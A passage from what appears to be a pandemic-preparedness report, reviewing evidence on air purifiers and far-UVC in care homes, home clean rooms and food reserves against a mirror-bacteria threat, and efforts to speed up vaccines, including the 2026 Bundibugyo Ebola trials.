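Guinea pigs provide some of the clearest evidence that cleaning the air prevents infection. In an experiment cited by Eadie and colleagues, 35 per cent of guinea pigs exposed to tuberculosis patients caught the disease, but only 9.5 per cent did when ordinary germicidal lamps treated the upper part of the room. Randomised trials have found much smaller effects in care homes, where residents can also catch infections at meals, from surfaces and from the staff who wash and dress them.

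*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, July 2025) reports a trial of conventional ultraviolet devices in four Australian care homes. The researchers divided each home into two zones and ran the devices in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of one zone for six weeks, then switched to the other. Zones averaged 3.81 respiratory infections per six-week period with the devices on and 4.17 with them off. The difference, about 9 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

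A second analysis found a statistically significant 12 per cent fewer infections a week. It deserves less weight because the researchers added it only after the trial ran longer than planned, but InSight+ (2026) presented the trial as showing a significant reduction. In the trial's protocol, Brass, Shoubridge and colleagues (2021) planned for enough residents to detect a 50 per cent cut. Detecting a 20 per cent cut takes about seven times as many infections.

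*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which randomly assigned 48 homes in England to use portable purifiers with high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters and 47 to carry on as usual. Of these, 91 homes finished. Residents who had a purifier in their bedroom as well as in the shared rooms had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 in the other homes. The results are compatible with anything from a 36 per cent cut in infections to a 33 per cent increase.

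Researchers disagree about how much the purifiers were used. Joseph Allen of Harvard told CIDRAP, in *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, that it wasn't clear how often the homes had used them. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* describes high compliance. Staff recorded that the typical bedroom purifier was in use on 97 per cent of days, but no researcher visited to check, and a purifier that was on when staff looked could have been off for hours afterwards. For *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters*, Rees, Kipping and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff and residents and concluded that poor use did not explain the result, although keeping the purifiers on took some effort and some residents disliked the draught.

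The low fan speed is a better explanation than switched-off machines. The homes ran the purifiers at 160 cubic metres an hour in shared rooms and 60 in bedrooms to limit noise and draughts. One unit in a lounge of 120 cubic metres would add only 1.3 air changes an hour. If the lounge already had 1.5, the purifier would cut the virus in the shared air by a little under half. If a third of infections came through shared air, infections would then fall by about 15 per cent, too little for the trial to detect. This is a guess, because nobody measured the air.

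A small effect could still be worth paying for. Fifteen purifiers would cost a home about £2,000 a year, including electricity and new filters. A 25 per cent cut in infections, which the trial can't rule out, would prevent about nine a winter in a home with 35 residents.

In June 2026, Kristensen and colleagues reported the first results for far-UVC in care homes. They compared two Danish homes that had lamps with ten that did not. One of the two had lamps only in its common rooms, and the other also had them in residents' bedrooms. The age-adjusted rate of infections treated in hospital was 0.12 times the usual rate in the home with fewer lamps and 0.69 times in the home with more. The second result could easily be due to chance.

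An 88 per cent cut from the smaller installation is hard to believe when the larger one achieved a much smaller cut. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and with one home in each lamp group they couldn't separate the effect of the lamps from other differences. For example, the home with the better result cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. The outcome also included urinary infections, many of which come from bacteria that people already carry. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

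Nix and colleagues designed such a trial in Nova Scotia. They put far-UVC lamps in the common areas of some parts of three care homes and identical-looking lamps that emitted no ultraviolet light in others, so that neither residents nor staff knew which they had. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* lists the trial as completed with 550 participants, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. The results may not settle the question, because Nix and colleagues calculated that detecting a 30 per cent cut would take 470 to 968 people, before allowing for the way infections cluster within a home. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes another blinded trial, which tests conventional ultraviolet devices in French nursing homes and counts only severe respiratory infections.

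### What the trials imply for a pandemic

These trials are good evidence that a few quiet purifiers or lamps in common areas won't halve ordinary winter infections in care homes. They don't show the effect of much more air cleaning in offices, schools and shops, where people share air for hours but rarely touch each other. In a severe pandemic, people would avoid close contact, so shared air would probably cause a larger share of the remaining infections. But a more contagious pathogen could infect people even when little of it was left in the air.

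Air cleaning would be especially useful where essential workers take their masks off. A worker who wears a mask with a protection factor of 100 for 95 per cent of a shift has an overall protection factor of only 17 (Project 6). If lamps and filters in the break room removed 90 per cent of the virus, the overall factor would rise to 69.

*Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* gives the strongest reason to install lamps before a pandemic, that they could slow an outbreak nobody has noticed yet. Suppose each infected person infects three others, half of them through shared air in public buildings. If air cleaning in all those buildings prevented 80 per cent of that half, each person would infect 1.8 others. After ten rounds of infection, one case would lead to about 360 new cases instead of 59,000. If only a fifth of the buildings had the equipment, the number would still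 be about 26,000. Large benefits require very wide adoption, and the outbreak in this example keeps growing even with the equipment in every public building.

Lamps and purifiers could not make an ordinary room safe from an environment-to-human threat, because contaminated air would keep leaking in. People would need a sealed room under positive pressure (Project 8).

### Filters first or lamps first

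Damon Binder, who writes about defences against pandemics, argued that filters should come first because they deliver air changes more cheaply. He had priced far-UVC using a $2,500 lamp. Kaufman replied that the $500 Aerolamp gives slightly more light, that people unplug noisy purifiers, and that far-UVC works better in large rooms because the light travels further before hitting a wall. The table uses Kaufman's figures to show the cost of one equivalent air change per hour over 11,000 hours, with the AirFanta 3Pro, a popular purifier, as the example of a filter.

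| Room | Purifier at full speed | Purifier at half speed | Aerolamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m³ meeting room | $53 | $106 | $53 |
| 600 m³ hall | $424 | $848 | $270 |
| 1,440 m³ hall with a high ceiling | $1,018 | $2,035 | $370 |

Kaufman gave lower figures for the lamp in the two halls, $230 and $316, but he calculated them from the output of a new lamp. The table allows for the lamp fading over time, as he did for the smaller room. The lamp still beats the purifier in both halls, even when the purifier runs at full speed.

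Binder has since added the Aerolamp to his comparison. He agrees that lamps do better in large rooms and that noise can be a problem, but thinks Kaufman may exaggerate how much cleaning a purifier loses at lower speeds. One review found a 40 per cent loss when the AirFanta was turned down from 56 to 45 decibels, which would make its cost in the meeting room $88 instead of $106.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about which rooms to consider. Filters also remove smoke, dust and pollen, so they are useful every day, and their performance doesn't depend on the microbe. If a new pathogen were a quarter as sensitive to far-UVC as the median microbe, the purifier at full speed would be cheaper than far-UVC in all three rooms. Filters are the better first purchase for homes and small offices, and lamps make most sense in halls where purifiers would be too loud or too many would be needed.

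Ultraviolet lamps inside air ducts get less attention. Kaufman points out that most buildings outside North America and Australia have no ducts, and that in buildings with ducts, a good filter already removes at least half of the particles passing through. *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes a study of these lamps in 81 nursing homes that found slightly fewer COVID-19 cases, but the difference could be due to chance.

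### Glycol vapour

Chemicals could also disinfect a building's air. Triethylene glycol, an ingredient of some theatrical fogs, can inactivate airborne microbes at concentrations too low to form a visible fog. Its vapour condenses on the tiny droplets that carry the microbes. Laboratory experiments in the 1940s showed that it quickly killed airborne bacteria and influenza virus. In 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency permitted emergency use of one glycol product in parts of the United States.

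It could be set up quickly in a pandemic, since a building manager could put a vaporiser in a hall in an afternoon. But everyone in the building would breathe the chemical for hours a day, its effect varies with humidity, and there is little modern evidence that it prevents infections in people. It still needs testing by researchers, and for now running a fog machine at home as a health measure is a bad idea.

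### No regulator vouches for the lamps

Anyone can buy a far-UVC lamp because no regulator has to approve it first, but this also means no regulator confirms that it works or is safe, according to *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, a Works in Progress article by an employee of Blueprint Biosecurity, which promotes the technology. No manufacturer wants to pay for a large trial that would benefit its competitors equally, so philanthropists or governments will have to. In March 2025, Blueprint published a plan that starts by measuring what doses real rooms need and what the light does to skin and indoor air, then moves on to randomised trials.

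In *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, Founders Pledge considers germicidal light promising but its safety, cost and real-world effect uncertain. It suggests supporting research without favouring one wavelength. That seems sensible, because older germicidal lamps have a longer track record and may be cheaper in some buildings.

### What a non-specialist can do

The best first step is to buy a good air purifier. A purifier's clean air delivery rate is the volume of clean air it produces per hour, and dividing this by the volume of the room gives the number of air changes per hour. A living room of 50 cubic metres needs 250 cubic metres an hour for five air changes. Since people rarely leave a purifier on its loudest setting, one rated at about 500 cubic metres an hour is a better choice. The purifiers in the English trial cost about £240 each, plus roughly £90 a year for electricity and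 filters. Ionisers, which shops also sell as air purifiers, can produce ozone and may do little to clean the air. In the United States, a box fan with furnace filters taped to it works well and costs less to buy. A purifier is also the main component of a home clean room (Project 8).

People who already have a purifier might consider a far-UVC lamp for a room where many people gather. They should buy only lamps that filter out the longer, more harmful wavelengths, follow the maker's instructions on height and angle, and keep some fresh air coming in. Ordinary germicidal lamps must never shine on people. Anyone with a condition or medicine that makes them sensitive to ultraviolet light should ask a doctor first. Kaufman has found that some buyers hesitate because the Aerolamp isn't certified. Its makers are working on a certified version that should cost less, so waiting for that version may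 be worthwhile.

Equipping a dance, a church or an office reaches more people for the same money. The dance Kaufman helped organise had four lamps on a stand on the stage. In the largest hall in the table above, four Aerolamps would cost $2,000 and add about 5.6 air changes an hour by his model, if their effects are additive. About 16 large purifiers would be needed to match that. If 100 people met there every week for five years, the lamps would cost about eight cents per person per visit. An organiser should get the committee's agreement, tell everyone who attends, and ask the insurer whether it requires certified equipment. In a dusty or polluted city, filters would be a better use of the money, because ultraviolet light doesn't remove dust or smoke.

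Individuals can also help produce better evidence. Care home managers, head teachers and employers with several similar buildings can offer them to researchers as trial sites, and residents or their families can agree to take part. Site managers can ask for air measurements and identical-looking dummy devices, both of which the English trial lacked. Anyone who installs equipment outside a trial can at least check weekly that it is still plugged in.

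One lamp or purifier has almost no effect on existential risk, though it may well prevent some colds and flu. The larger benefit comes from showing that ordinary venues will pay for clean air, which gives manufacturers a reason to build the factories that a pandemic would require. Persuading a school district or a chain of gyms to equip every building would therefore help much more than buying a lamp for one's own home.

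## Project 8: Home clean rooms and food reserves

This project aims to work out how ordinary households could turn a bedroom into a clean room at short notice, and to build up enough food to last until better defences exist. Lamps and purifiers in shared buildings (Project 7) target germs that come from the people in the room, but in an environment-to-human threat such as mirror bacteria (Project 2), contaminated outdoor air would leak into every building. A respirator (Project 6) would protect someone on a trip outside, but nobody can eat, drink or sleep in one for months, so people would also need at least one room with very clean air. They would need stored food because the same organism might kill crops or make it impossible to farm outdoors.

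People have lived behind such barriers before. David Vetter, an American boy born without a working immune system, spent 12 years in sterile plastic enclosures. Finland and Switzerland have enough bomb shelters for nearly all their residents, and these can also keep out biological and chemical agents. But the two countries have only about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, and nearly everyone else would have to improvise protection.

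### Why a purifier isn't enough

A typical house lets in enough outdoor air each hour to replace half the air in a room, so closing the door only delays exposure. The air inside would be 39 per cent as contaminated as the air outside after one hour, and 92 per cent after five.

A purifier helps, but it has to clean air much faster than outdoor air leaks in. Suppose it cleans ten times the room's volume each hour. Particles enter at 0.5 times the outdoor concentration and are removed at 10.5 times the indoor concentration (10 through the purifier and 0.5 through the cracks). The indoor concentration settles at 0.5 ÷ 10.5 of the outdoor concentration, a protection factor of 21. Reaching 1,000 this way would take about 500 room volumes an hour, or more than 20 large purifiers at full speed in a bedroom of 30 cubic metres.

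A better filter hardly changes this, because the purifier cleans the air only after it has entered the room. *CBR Threat Protection* (2020), US government guidance on shelters against chemical, biological and radiological hazards, gives an example in which improving the filter from 99 to 99.999 per cent efficiency raises the protection factor of such a room by only about 1 per cent.

Sealing the cracks works much better, but it also traps the carbon dioxide that people breathe out. The table is for two resting adults in the same bedroom, each producing about 18 litres of it an hour, with the purifier still cleaning ten room volumes an hour.

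| Outdoor air leaking in per hour | Protection factor | Eventual carbon dioxide level |
|---|---|---|
| Half the room's volume | 21 | 0.3% |
| A tenth | 101 | 1.2% |
| A hundredth | 1,001 | 12% |

The American workplace limit for carbon dioxide is 0.5 per cent averaged over a working day, and 4 per cent is immediately dangerous. In a room sealed tightly enough to reach a protection factor of 1,000, the level would pass 4 per cent after about 40 hours. A purifier doesn't remove carbon dioxide, so nobody should sleep in a taped-up room without fresh air. Heaters that burn fuel are even more dangerous, because they can fill a sealed room with carbon monoxide.

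### Filtered air under pressure

Cleaning the air on its way in avoids this problem. A fan draws outdoor air through a good filter and blows it into the room, which raises the pressure slightly. Air then flows out through every crack, which keeps particles from drifting in. All the air that people breathe has passed through the filter, so the protection factor depends mainly on the filter's efficiency. According to *CBR Threat Protection*, the same improvement in filter efficiency raises the protection factor a thousandfold in such a room.

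A HEPA filter stops at least 99.97 per cent of particles about 0.3 micrometres across, the hardest size to catch, which gives a protection factor of about 3,300. It stops more than 99.999 per cent of particles between 1 and 10 micrometres, the most likely size for airborne bacteria, which gives a factor of over 100,000. The fan also brings in fresh air, which keeps carbon dioxide from building up. The guidance recommends about 25 cubic metres of fresh air an hour for each person and sets a minimum of about 8.5.

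Small mistakes can remove most of this protection. If 1 per cent of the air leaks around the filter, the protection factor falls to about 100, however good the filter is. Leaks in the duct matter less if the fan is at the room end and the duct is inside the room, because any gap then draws in air that is already clean.

Wind is the other difficulty, since a strong gust can push outside air in against the pressure. *Surviving Mirror Life*, a draft manual by someone who has run thousands of leakage tests on American houses, suggests that about 25 pascals would protect most homes. That equals the pressure of a 23 km/h wind hitting a wall head-on, but a 46 km/h gust exerts about 100 pascals.

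The manual also gives figures for how much houses leak and how powerful their fans are. The airflows in the middle column follow from those figures and the usual rule for how leakage rises with pressure.

| Home | Airflow that would hold 25 pascals (m³ per hour) | Strongest fan likely to be there (m³ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Older house in the north-eastern United States | About 4,300 | 1,400–3,400 (furnace or air conditioner) |
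| The same house after intensive sealing | 2,900–3,200 | 1,400–3,400 |
| Very airtight European house | 300–900 | 170–700 (ventilation unit, with both its fans blowing inwards) |
| Home with only a kitchen or bathroom extractor | Varies widely | 70–140 |

Fans move less air than their rating when they have to push it through a dense filter, so few families could pressurise a whole house. The manual's alternative is to seal off and pressurise only part of it. A room in the middle of the building is best, because the rest of the house shields it from the wind. People tend to tape up windows and doors, but most of the air usually comes in where the walls meet the floor and ceiling.

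### What tests have shown

In a quick attempt with only tape and towels, Bakerlee's colleagues cut the particles that are hardest to filter about thirtyfold. The 2026 list's target for the end of 2027 is a public, peer-reviewed guide that lets untrained households cut particles up to 10 micrometres a thousandfold and maintain that reduction for at least seven days.

The gap between 30 and 1,000 is smaller than it looks, because larger particles are easier to stop. But if testers measure by weight, as they usually do for particles of this size, a room could meet the target and still let in too many particles the size of a bacterium, because a grain 10 micrometres across weighs about as much as a thousand of them. Any guide should also report results for particles of about one micrometre.

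"The Four Pillars" has a similar goal of three to five logs, in a building that randomly chosen people could convert within two weeks. Snyder-Beattie thinks $5 million to $10 million a year might achieve it. Much of the research comes from his colleague Adin Richards, who has argued that people may be able to improvise a high-grade shelter. Ordinary house insulation might serve as a filter, a furnace fan could push air through it, and people could make a surface disinfectant by running an electric current through salt water. These proposals still need testing, partly because some insulation sheds fibres (Project 6).

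Most published tests of homemade equipment cover purifiers that clean the air already in a room. In *The Effectiveness of DIY Air Filtration Units*, researchers at NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute, attached furnace filters to box fans in a room ventilated like a poorly aired classroom. The best version cut exposure by 73 per cent, which is less than a fourfold reduction. Portland State University's *The Cocoon* gives instructions for a cleaner that blows air through a large sock of household fabric, which the researchers found effective in laboratory and field tests. The sock might be useful in a clean room because its large area lets a weak fan move a lot of air. But its makers designed it to clean indoor air, and nobody appears to have tested it as the only barrier against contaminated air from outside.

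Real homes can be hard to seal and pressurise. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, chillphysicsenjoyer describes trying to pressurise a British flat without damaging it. The flat has no ducts, planning rules forbid cutting through the window, and the window is large and opens awkwardly. Tarpaulin and tape failed because the tape wouldn't stick to brick. Rigid insulation board was easy to cut and fitted the window, but it was bulky and messy. By the end of that instalment, chillphysicsenjoyer still had no good way to seal the board to the wall and had not yet installed a fan or filter. Households in an emergency would face the same problems with less time.

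Purpose-built shelters can protect people much better, but they cost much more. One designer, who has since founded a company to sell them, planned an inflatable plastic bubble inside a garage or barn, with several filters in a row. He assumed that every cubic metre of air held ten million deadly bacteria, as many as all the bacteria in the same volume of air in the worst dust storms on record. He wanted at most a 1 per cent chance that any would reach the four occupants in a year, which takes 14 logs of filtration. Rows of filters at a Cold War plutonium plant achieved about 12 logs on average, so he thinks 14 is feasible.

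He put the materials at roughly $10,000 a person, including food, power and protective suits but not labour. At that price, shelters for everyone in the United States would cost more than $3 trillion. The suits, with a protection factor of about 50,000, also protect far less than the shelter. At the outdoor concentration he assumed, someone who went out in a suit for an hour would still inhale about 170 bacteria, so the highest levels of protection would matter only to people who never left. Such shelters might preserve a small group, but they can't replace home clean rooms for everyone else.

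### Measuring very clean air

Without measurements, people could trust a room that doesn't work or abandon one that does. Professional particle counters cost thousands of dollars. Simple ones cost about $70, and the sensor alone costs about $20, but each can measure particle levels only over a 500- to 1,000-fold range. When the outdoor air has enough particles for a counter inside the room to detect any, it has too many for the counter outside to measure.

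Testers can get round this by using four cheap counters in a chain:

1. Put all four in the same air and note any differences between them, so that their readings can be compared.
2. Place one counter in the outer room and one in the clean room.
3. Place the third in a box that receives outer-room air through a filter that stops about 95 per cent of particles, and the fourth in a box behind a HEPA filter.
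4. Fill the outer room with fine salt particles, then let a purifier slowly remove them while all four counters record.

At any moment some of the counters are out of range, but each neighbouring pair in the chain is in range at the same time for part of the experiment. Suppose the outer room is 20 times dirtier than the first box, the first box is 167 times dirtier than the second, and the second is 30 times dirtier than the clean room. Multiplying these ratios gives a protection factor of about 100,000. The counters don't need to be accurate, since only the ratios matter. Someone with two counters can get a similar answer by measuring for longer, because sensitivity increases roughly in proportion to measuring time.

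Measuring inside a mask is harder. The space is too small for current sensors, and a standard fit test draws air through a hole in the mask, so the mask can't protect its wearer during the test. If a mask has a valve, testers can sample the air coming out of it. A standard port on new masks would be better, and sampling inside a ventilated hood is easier still. The 2026 list's target is a sensor that, by the end of 2027, could do both jobs, detect a thousandfold difference, and either cost under $1 to stockpile or have a proven plan for rapid manufacture. One experimenter estimates that a cheap room counter could cost about $15 at scale, so the price target looks very ambitious, although fast manufacture in an emergency might be enough.

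### Is a thousandfold enough?

A commenter on the 2026 list questioned the target of a thousandfold cut. If a single bacterium can kill, and people want no more than a 1 per cent chance of dying, that cut is enough only if they would have inhaled ten or fewer bacteria without protection, which would be very little contamination.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the bacterium. It assumes that someone inhales 15 cubic metres of air a day for a year in a room with a protection factor of 1,000.

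| Chance that each inhaled bacterium kills | Outdoor level that gives a 1% chance of death in a year |
|---|---|
| Certain | One in 550 m³ |
| 1 in 100 | One in 5.5 m³ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 in each m³ |

Outdoor air holds thousands to millions of ordinary bacteria per cubic metre, so even the last row allows mirror bacteria only a small share of the total.

Snyder-Beattie's team replied that the organism's share would probably be small (Project 2), since even the most common species usually makes up little of a natural community of microbes. The infectious dose might also be well above one microbe, because the airways clear much of what people inhale. The team noted, however, that the doses for tuberculosis and Q fever are low. Most importantly, the target is meant to keep people alive for a year or a few years while others build better protection or develop drugs. Early on, the organism would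 still be spreading, so its concentrations might be lower.

The reply is reasonable, but it means that whether the thousandfold target is enough depends on two unknown numbers. It's worth building for more protection where that costs little, and a pressurised room with a sound HEPA filter already exceeds the target. As with masks (Project 6), short lapses would matter a lot. Someone who stepped outside without a mask for five minutes a day would cut their overall protection factor from 1,000 to about 220.

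### Power cuts and time

Another commenter pointed out that home clean rooms depend on electricity. When the fan stops, the room loses pressure and outdoor air leaks in. If the room exchanges half its air each hour, one hour without power would expose people about as much as nine days of normal running. Sealing the cracks so that the room exchanges only a tenth of its air each hour would reduce that to about two days, so good sealing matters even with a strong fan.

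A battery can cover most outages. By one estimate, about $190 of battery and parts could run a $164 purifier for nearly 13 days at a low setting that moves 240 cubic metres an hour, or for less than two days at full speed. Solar panels, generators and electric cars could recharge the battery. The estimate assumes the purifier is used in the normal way. Nobody has measured whether it could keep a room pressurised. Its owner guesses that it might manage 10 pascals, which would be useful only inside a building that blocks the wind. Everyone in the house should also keep a respirator beside the bed.

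Batteries only cover temporary outages, so the plan depends on masked workers keeping the grid and water supply running. Home clean rooms would therefore be of little use without the respirator stockpiles in Project 6. The plan also depends on somebody finding a lasting solution, since an organism established in soil would not go away on its own. The seven-day test is only a first step, because over a year filters clog, fans wear out and people get careless.

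### Food reserves

According to the 2026 list, a pathogen of this kind could make outdoor farming impossible for a year or more. The list proposes that at least three major industrial economies increase their food stockpiles by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2027.

The world's grain stocks would last between three and four months at current rates of use, and China holds about half of them. Much of that use is for animal feed and fuel. If people ate all of it instead, the stocks of about 900 million tonnes would meet everyone's calorie needs for almost six months, provided that the grain reached them. Increasing stocks by 25 per cent everywhere would add about six weeks. That is far short of a year, but it might be affordable. One person needs about 19 kilograms of grain a month, so an extra month's supply for 340 million Americans would cost around $1.6 billion at $250 a tonne, plus storage.

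The stocks are meant to feed people until other sources of food can be built. Richards has studied bacteria that feed on methane, the main component of natural gas, and algae that grow in closed, lit tanks. Neither needs farmland, and the tanks would isolate the food from the environment outside. Building enough of them would take a long time and a working industry. One commenter doubted that a huge shift to indoor production was realistic, since it would rely on the same factories and power supplies that the disaster threatened.

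Another commenter argued that governments should first prepare to expand production of cheaper foods that might survive mirror bacteria, such as seaweed, duckweed, shellfish and deep-sea fish. This would cost much less before a disaster than building up extra stocks of grain, and it would also help in other disasters, such as a blight that killed major crops. But nobody knows whether seaweed or shellfish would resist mirror bacteria, and they grow in open water where they couldn't be protected. Stored grain can feed people whatever happens to the sea. A sensible government would buy some extra grain and spend a little on finding out which cheap foods could be scaled up quickly.

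### What a non-specialist can do

Testing designs is the most useful contribution, because few people have done it and a good design could protect millions of households. A tester needs a spare room, a fan, a filter and a particle counter costing about $70. The tester can first hold a strip of tissue paper at the gap under the door, where it should blow outwards if the room is under pressure, then compare particle levels inside and outside, and then try the four-counter method. As with homemade respirators (Project 6), the most valuable results would come from people who have never seen the design.

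Nobody should breathe the salt cloud, so testers should read the counters from another room and wear a P100 or P3 respirator if they have to go in. The cloud can set off or damage smoke alarms, so anyone who removes one should put it back right after the test. Anyone who stays in a sealed room needs a carbon dioxide monitor and a working supply of fresh air, and should never run a fuel-burning heater there.

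Builders, heating engineers and energy auditors have an advantage, because they know where houses leak and many own the equipment to measure it. They could test how much air it takes to hold one bedroom at 25 pascals in a range of local houses, and hardly anyone has published such results. Designs for flats without ducts are especially scarce. Coefficient Giving has said it will consider funding this kind of work, and Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, describe seed grants from BlueDot for people who want to start biosecurity projects.

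Storing food is cheaper and easier. Three months of calories for one adult is about 56 kilograms of rice, flour and dried beans, which costs perhaps $100 in bulk and keeps for years if it stays dry. A sensible start is two weeks of food the household already eats, drinking water, and a way to cook without mains power, with vitamins added for longer periods. The supply would also help in a flood or after a job loss. People should build it up slowly in normal times, because panic buying would only take food from others.

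Residents can also ask local emergency planners a few questions. Does the emergency plan cover weeks when most people have to stay indoors? Which public buildings have filtered, pressurized air, and could they house people who can't make a clean room at home? Who would send out instructions for improvised clean rooms, and what evidence would those instructions be based on? Most planners will have no answer to the last question, because no validated guide exists yet, but asking could lead them to look into it. A planner who agrees to test a draft guide with a few local households would give its designers the kind of evidence they most lack.

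## Project 9: Faster vaccines and drugs

This project aims to have medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) ready much sooner after a new pathogen appears. Masks (Project 6) and clean rooms (Project 8) protect people in the meantime, but people who depend on them can't go back to ordinary life until the pathogen disappears or something, most likely a vaccine or drug, makes it less dangerous.

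### From genetic sequence to injection

The British regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 on 2 December 2020, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. No previous vaccine had been developed nearly as fast. The table covers Moderna's vaccine up to the efficacy trial and Pfizer-BioNTech's after that. Both efficacy trials began on 27 July.

| Step | What happens | Time for COVID-19 |
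|---|---|---|
| Design | Scientists choose which part of the virus to show the immune system | 2 days |
| First doses | A factory makes a small batch and checks its purity | 63 days |
| Safety trials | Dozens and then hundreds of volunteers take it, to find the right dose and any side effects | 133 days |
| Efficacy trial | Tens of thousands take the vaccine or a dummy until enough of them fall ill to compare | 105 days |
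| Approval | Regulators examine the results | 23 days |
| Distribution | Factories and health services supply everyone else | About 11 months until half the world had a first dose |

Design was quick because researchers had spent years studying the related coronavirus that causes MERS and already knew which protein to copy. Both vaccines used mRNA, genetic instructions from which the body makes a harmless piece of the virus, so the factories mainly had to change the sequence. Governments also paid for mass production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

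The two trial stages took 238 of the 326 days. An efficacy trial can't end until enough people have caught the disease. Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. If 20,000 people receive the placebo and 0.1 per cent fall ill each week, it takes eight weeks to reach 160 cases. Adding volunteers shortens the wait but makes the trial harder to organise.

### What the 100 Days Mission would change

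The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. It launched the 100 Days Mission with Britain during the country's G7 presidency in 2021 (CEPI, *100 Days Mission*). The goal is to be ready to produce safe and effective tests, drugs and vaccines at scale within 100 days of identifying a viral threat. The deadline is for starting mass production, so most people would still be unvaccinated on day 100. Lucera (2026), CEPI's strategy director, writes in *From pandemic to preparedness* that the 100 days start only after someone has detected and characterised the threat, so the mission depends on early warning (Project 5).

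Since trials take the most time, the main idea is to do much of the testing in advance. A prototype vaccine targets one member of a virus family, and scientists take it through safety trials before any outbreak. When a dangerous relative appears, they put the new sequence into the same vaccine and keep the dose, the manufacturing process and much of the safety record. If earlier research has shown what level of antibodies protects people, a trial can measure antibodies in a few weeks instead of waiting for infections. Regulators accept this approach for the yearly update of flu vaccines. About 25 virus families include members that infect people, so covering them all is feasible. A prototype would be little use against a pathogen outside those families.

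Broad-spectrum drugs target a feature that many related viruses share, so doctors could have one ready before an outbreak. Remdesivir, which researchers had tested against Ebola, received American emergency authorisation for COVID-19 in May 2020, seven months before any vaccine, although its benefit was modest. Paxlovid, a more effective pill, arrived in December 2021, a year after the vaccines. Developing a new drug usually takes longer than adapting a vaccine.

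Standby factories address the last row of the table. Reserving space in factories that already make vaccines is safer than paying for plants that sit idle until an emergency, because idle plants lose skilled staff and good habits. In 2021, workers contaminated about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine at a Baltimore plant that the US government had paid to keep ready. The European Union has contracts that reserve space in working factories for up to 325 million doses a year, at a cost of up to €160 million a year. Giving two doses to each of its 450 million residents from that reserve alone would take nearly three years.

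### A real test in 2026

In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". A few months later, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested the target. The outbreak was caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which scientists had identified in Uganda in 2007 but which still had no approved vaccine. *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years* (Jimenez and Nsofor, 2026) blames the lack of a vaccine on a failure to invest rather than on any scientific obstacle.

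The early steps went quickly. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that CEPI awarded its first vaccine contracts within two weeks of the emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India then took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of an Oxford University candidate, which uses the same technology as the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. Researchers injected the first volunteer on 24 July, 80 days after the first reported case, but there was still no approved vaccine on day 100 of the emergency.

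The first efficacy trial began on 26 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). It started with Ervebo, a vaccine already licensed against a related Ebola virus. Although Ervebo needed no new design or factory, it entered the trial more than five months after the emergency declaration. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) dates the Oxford vaccine's entry to 30 November, 129 days after its first volunteer. The same stage took 133 days for COVID-19.

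Five years of work on the 100-day goal had therefore barely shortened the slowest early stage, at least in this case. The comparison is a little unfair, because COVID-19 vaccines had far more money and the Congolese trial has to find and vaccinate the contacts of confirmed patients during a severe outbreak. But even Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, describe weak surveillance, slow financing and late trials as obstacles that faster vaccine design can't remove. They put the emergency funding gap at $128 million. The outbreak had killed more than 1,000 people when the Oxford trial started, and nearly 6,000 when efficacy testing began.

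The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses, so a good result could lead to wider vaccination quickly. A second candidate, an mRNA vaccine from Moderna, is due to join the trial.

### Funding and the American retreat from mRNA

CEPI needs $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031 and had secured $1.1 billion when it launched its plan. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* reports that much of the secured money was left over from earlier funding. In September, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million, nearly all from Norway and Britain, which would cover about a tenth of the remaining $2.5 billion.

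The United States has been the other main funder, through an agency called BARDA. On 5 August 2025 the US health department, HHS, began winding down BARDA's mRNA vaccine work, which affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. It let a few late-stage contracts finish and did not cut other uses of mRNA. Three months earlier it had revoked a contract of nearly $600 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

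Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and promised to fund broader alternatives such as vaccines made from whole viruses. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasted longer and would matter more in a catastrophic pandemic. Kennedy's critics can overstate how much fast vaccine development depends on mRNA. Chinese companies began human trials of whole-virus COVID-19 vaccines a month after Moderna began testing its mRNA vaccine, and Oxford's Ebola candidate isn't an mRNA vaccine. However, making a whole-virus vaccine requires growing large amounts of the pathogen, which would be a serious hazard if the pathogen were exceptionally lethal.

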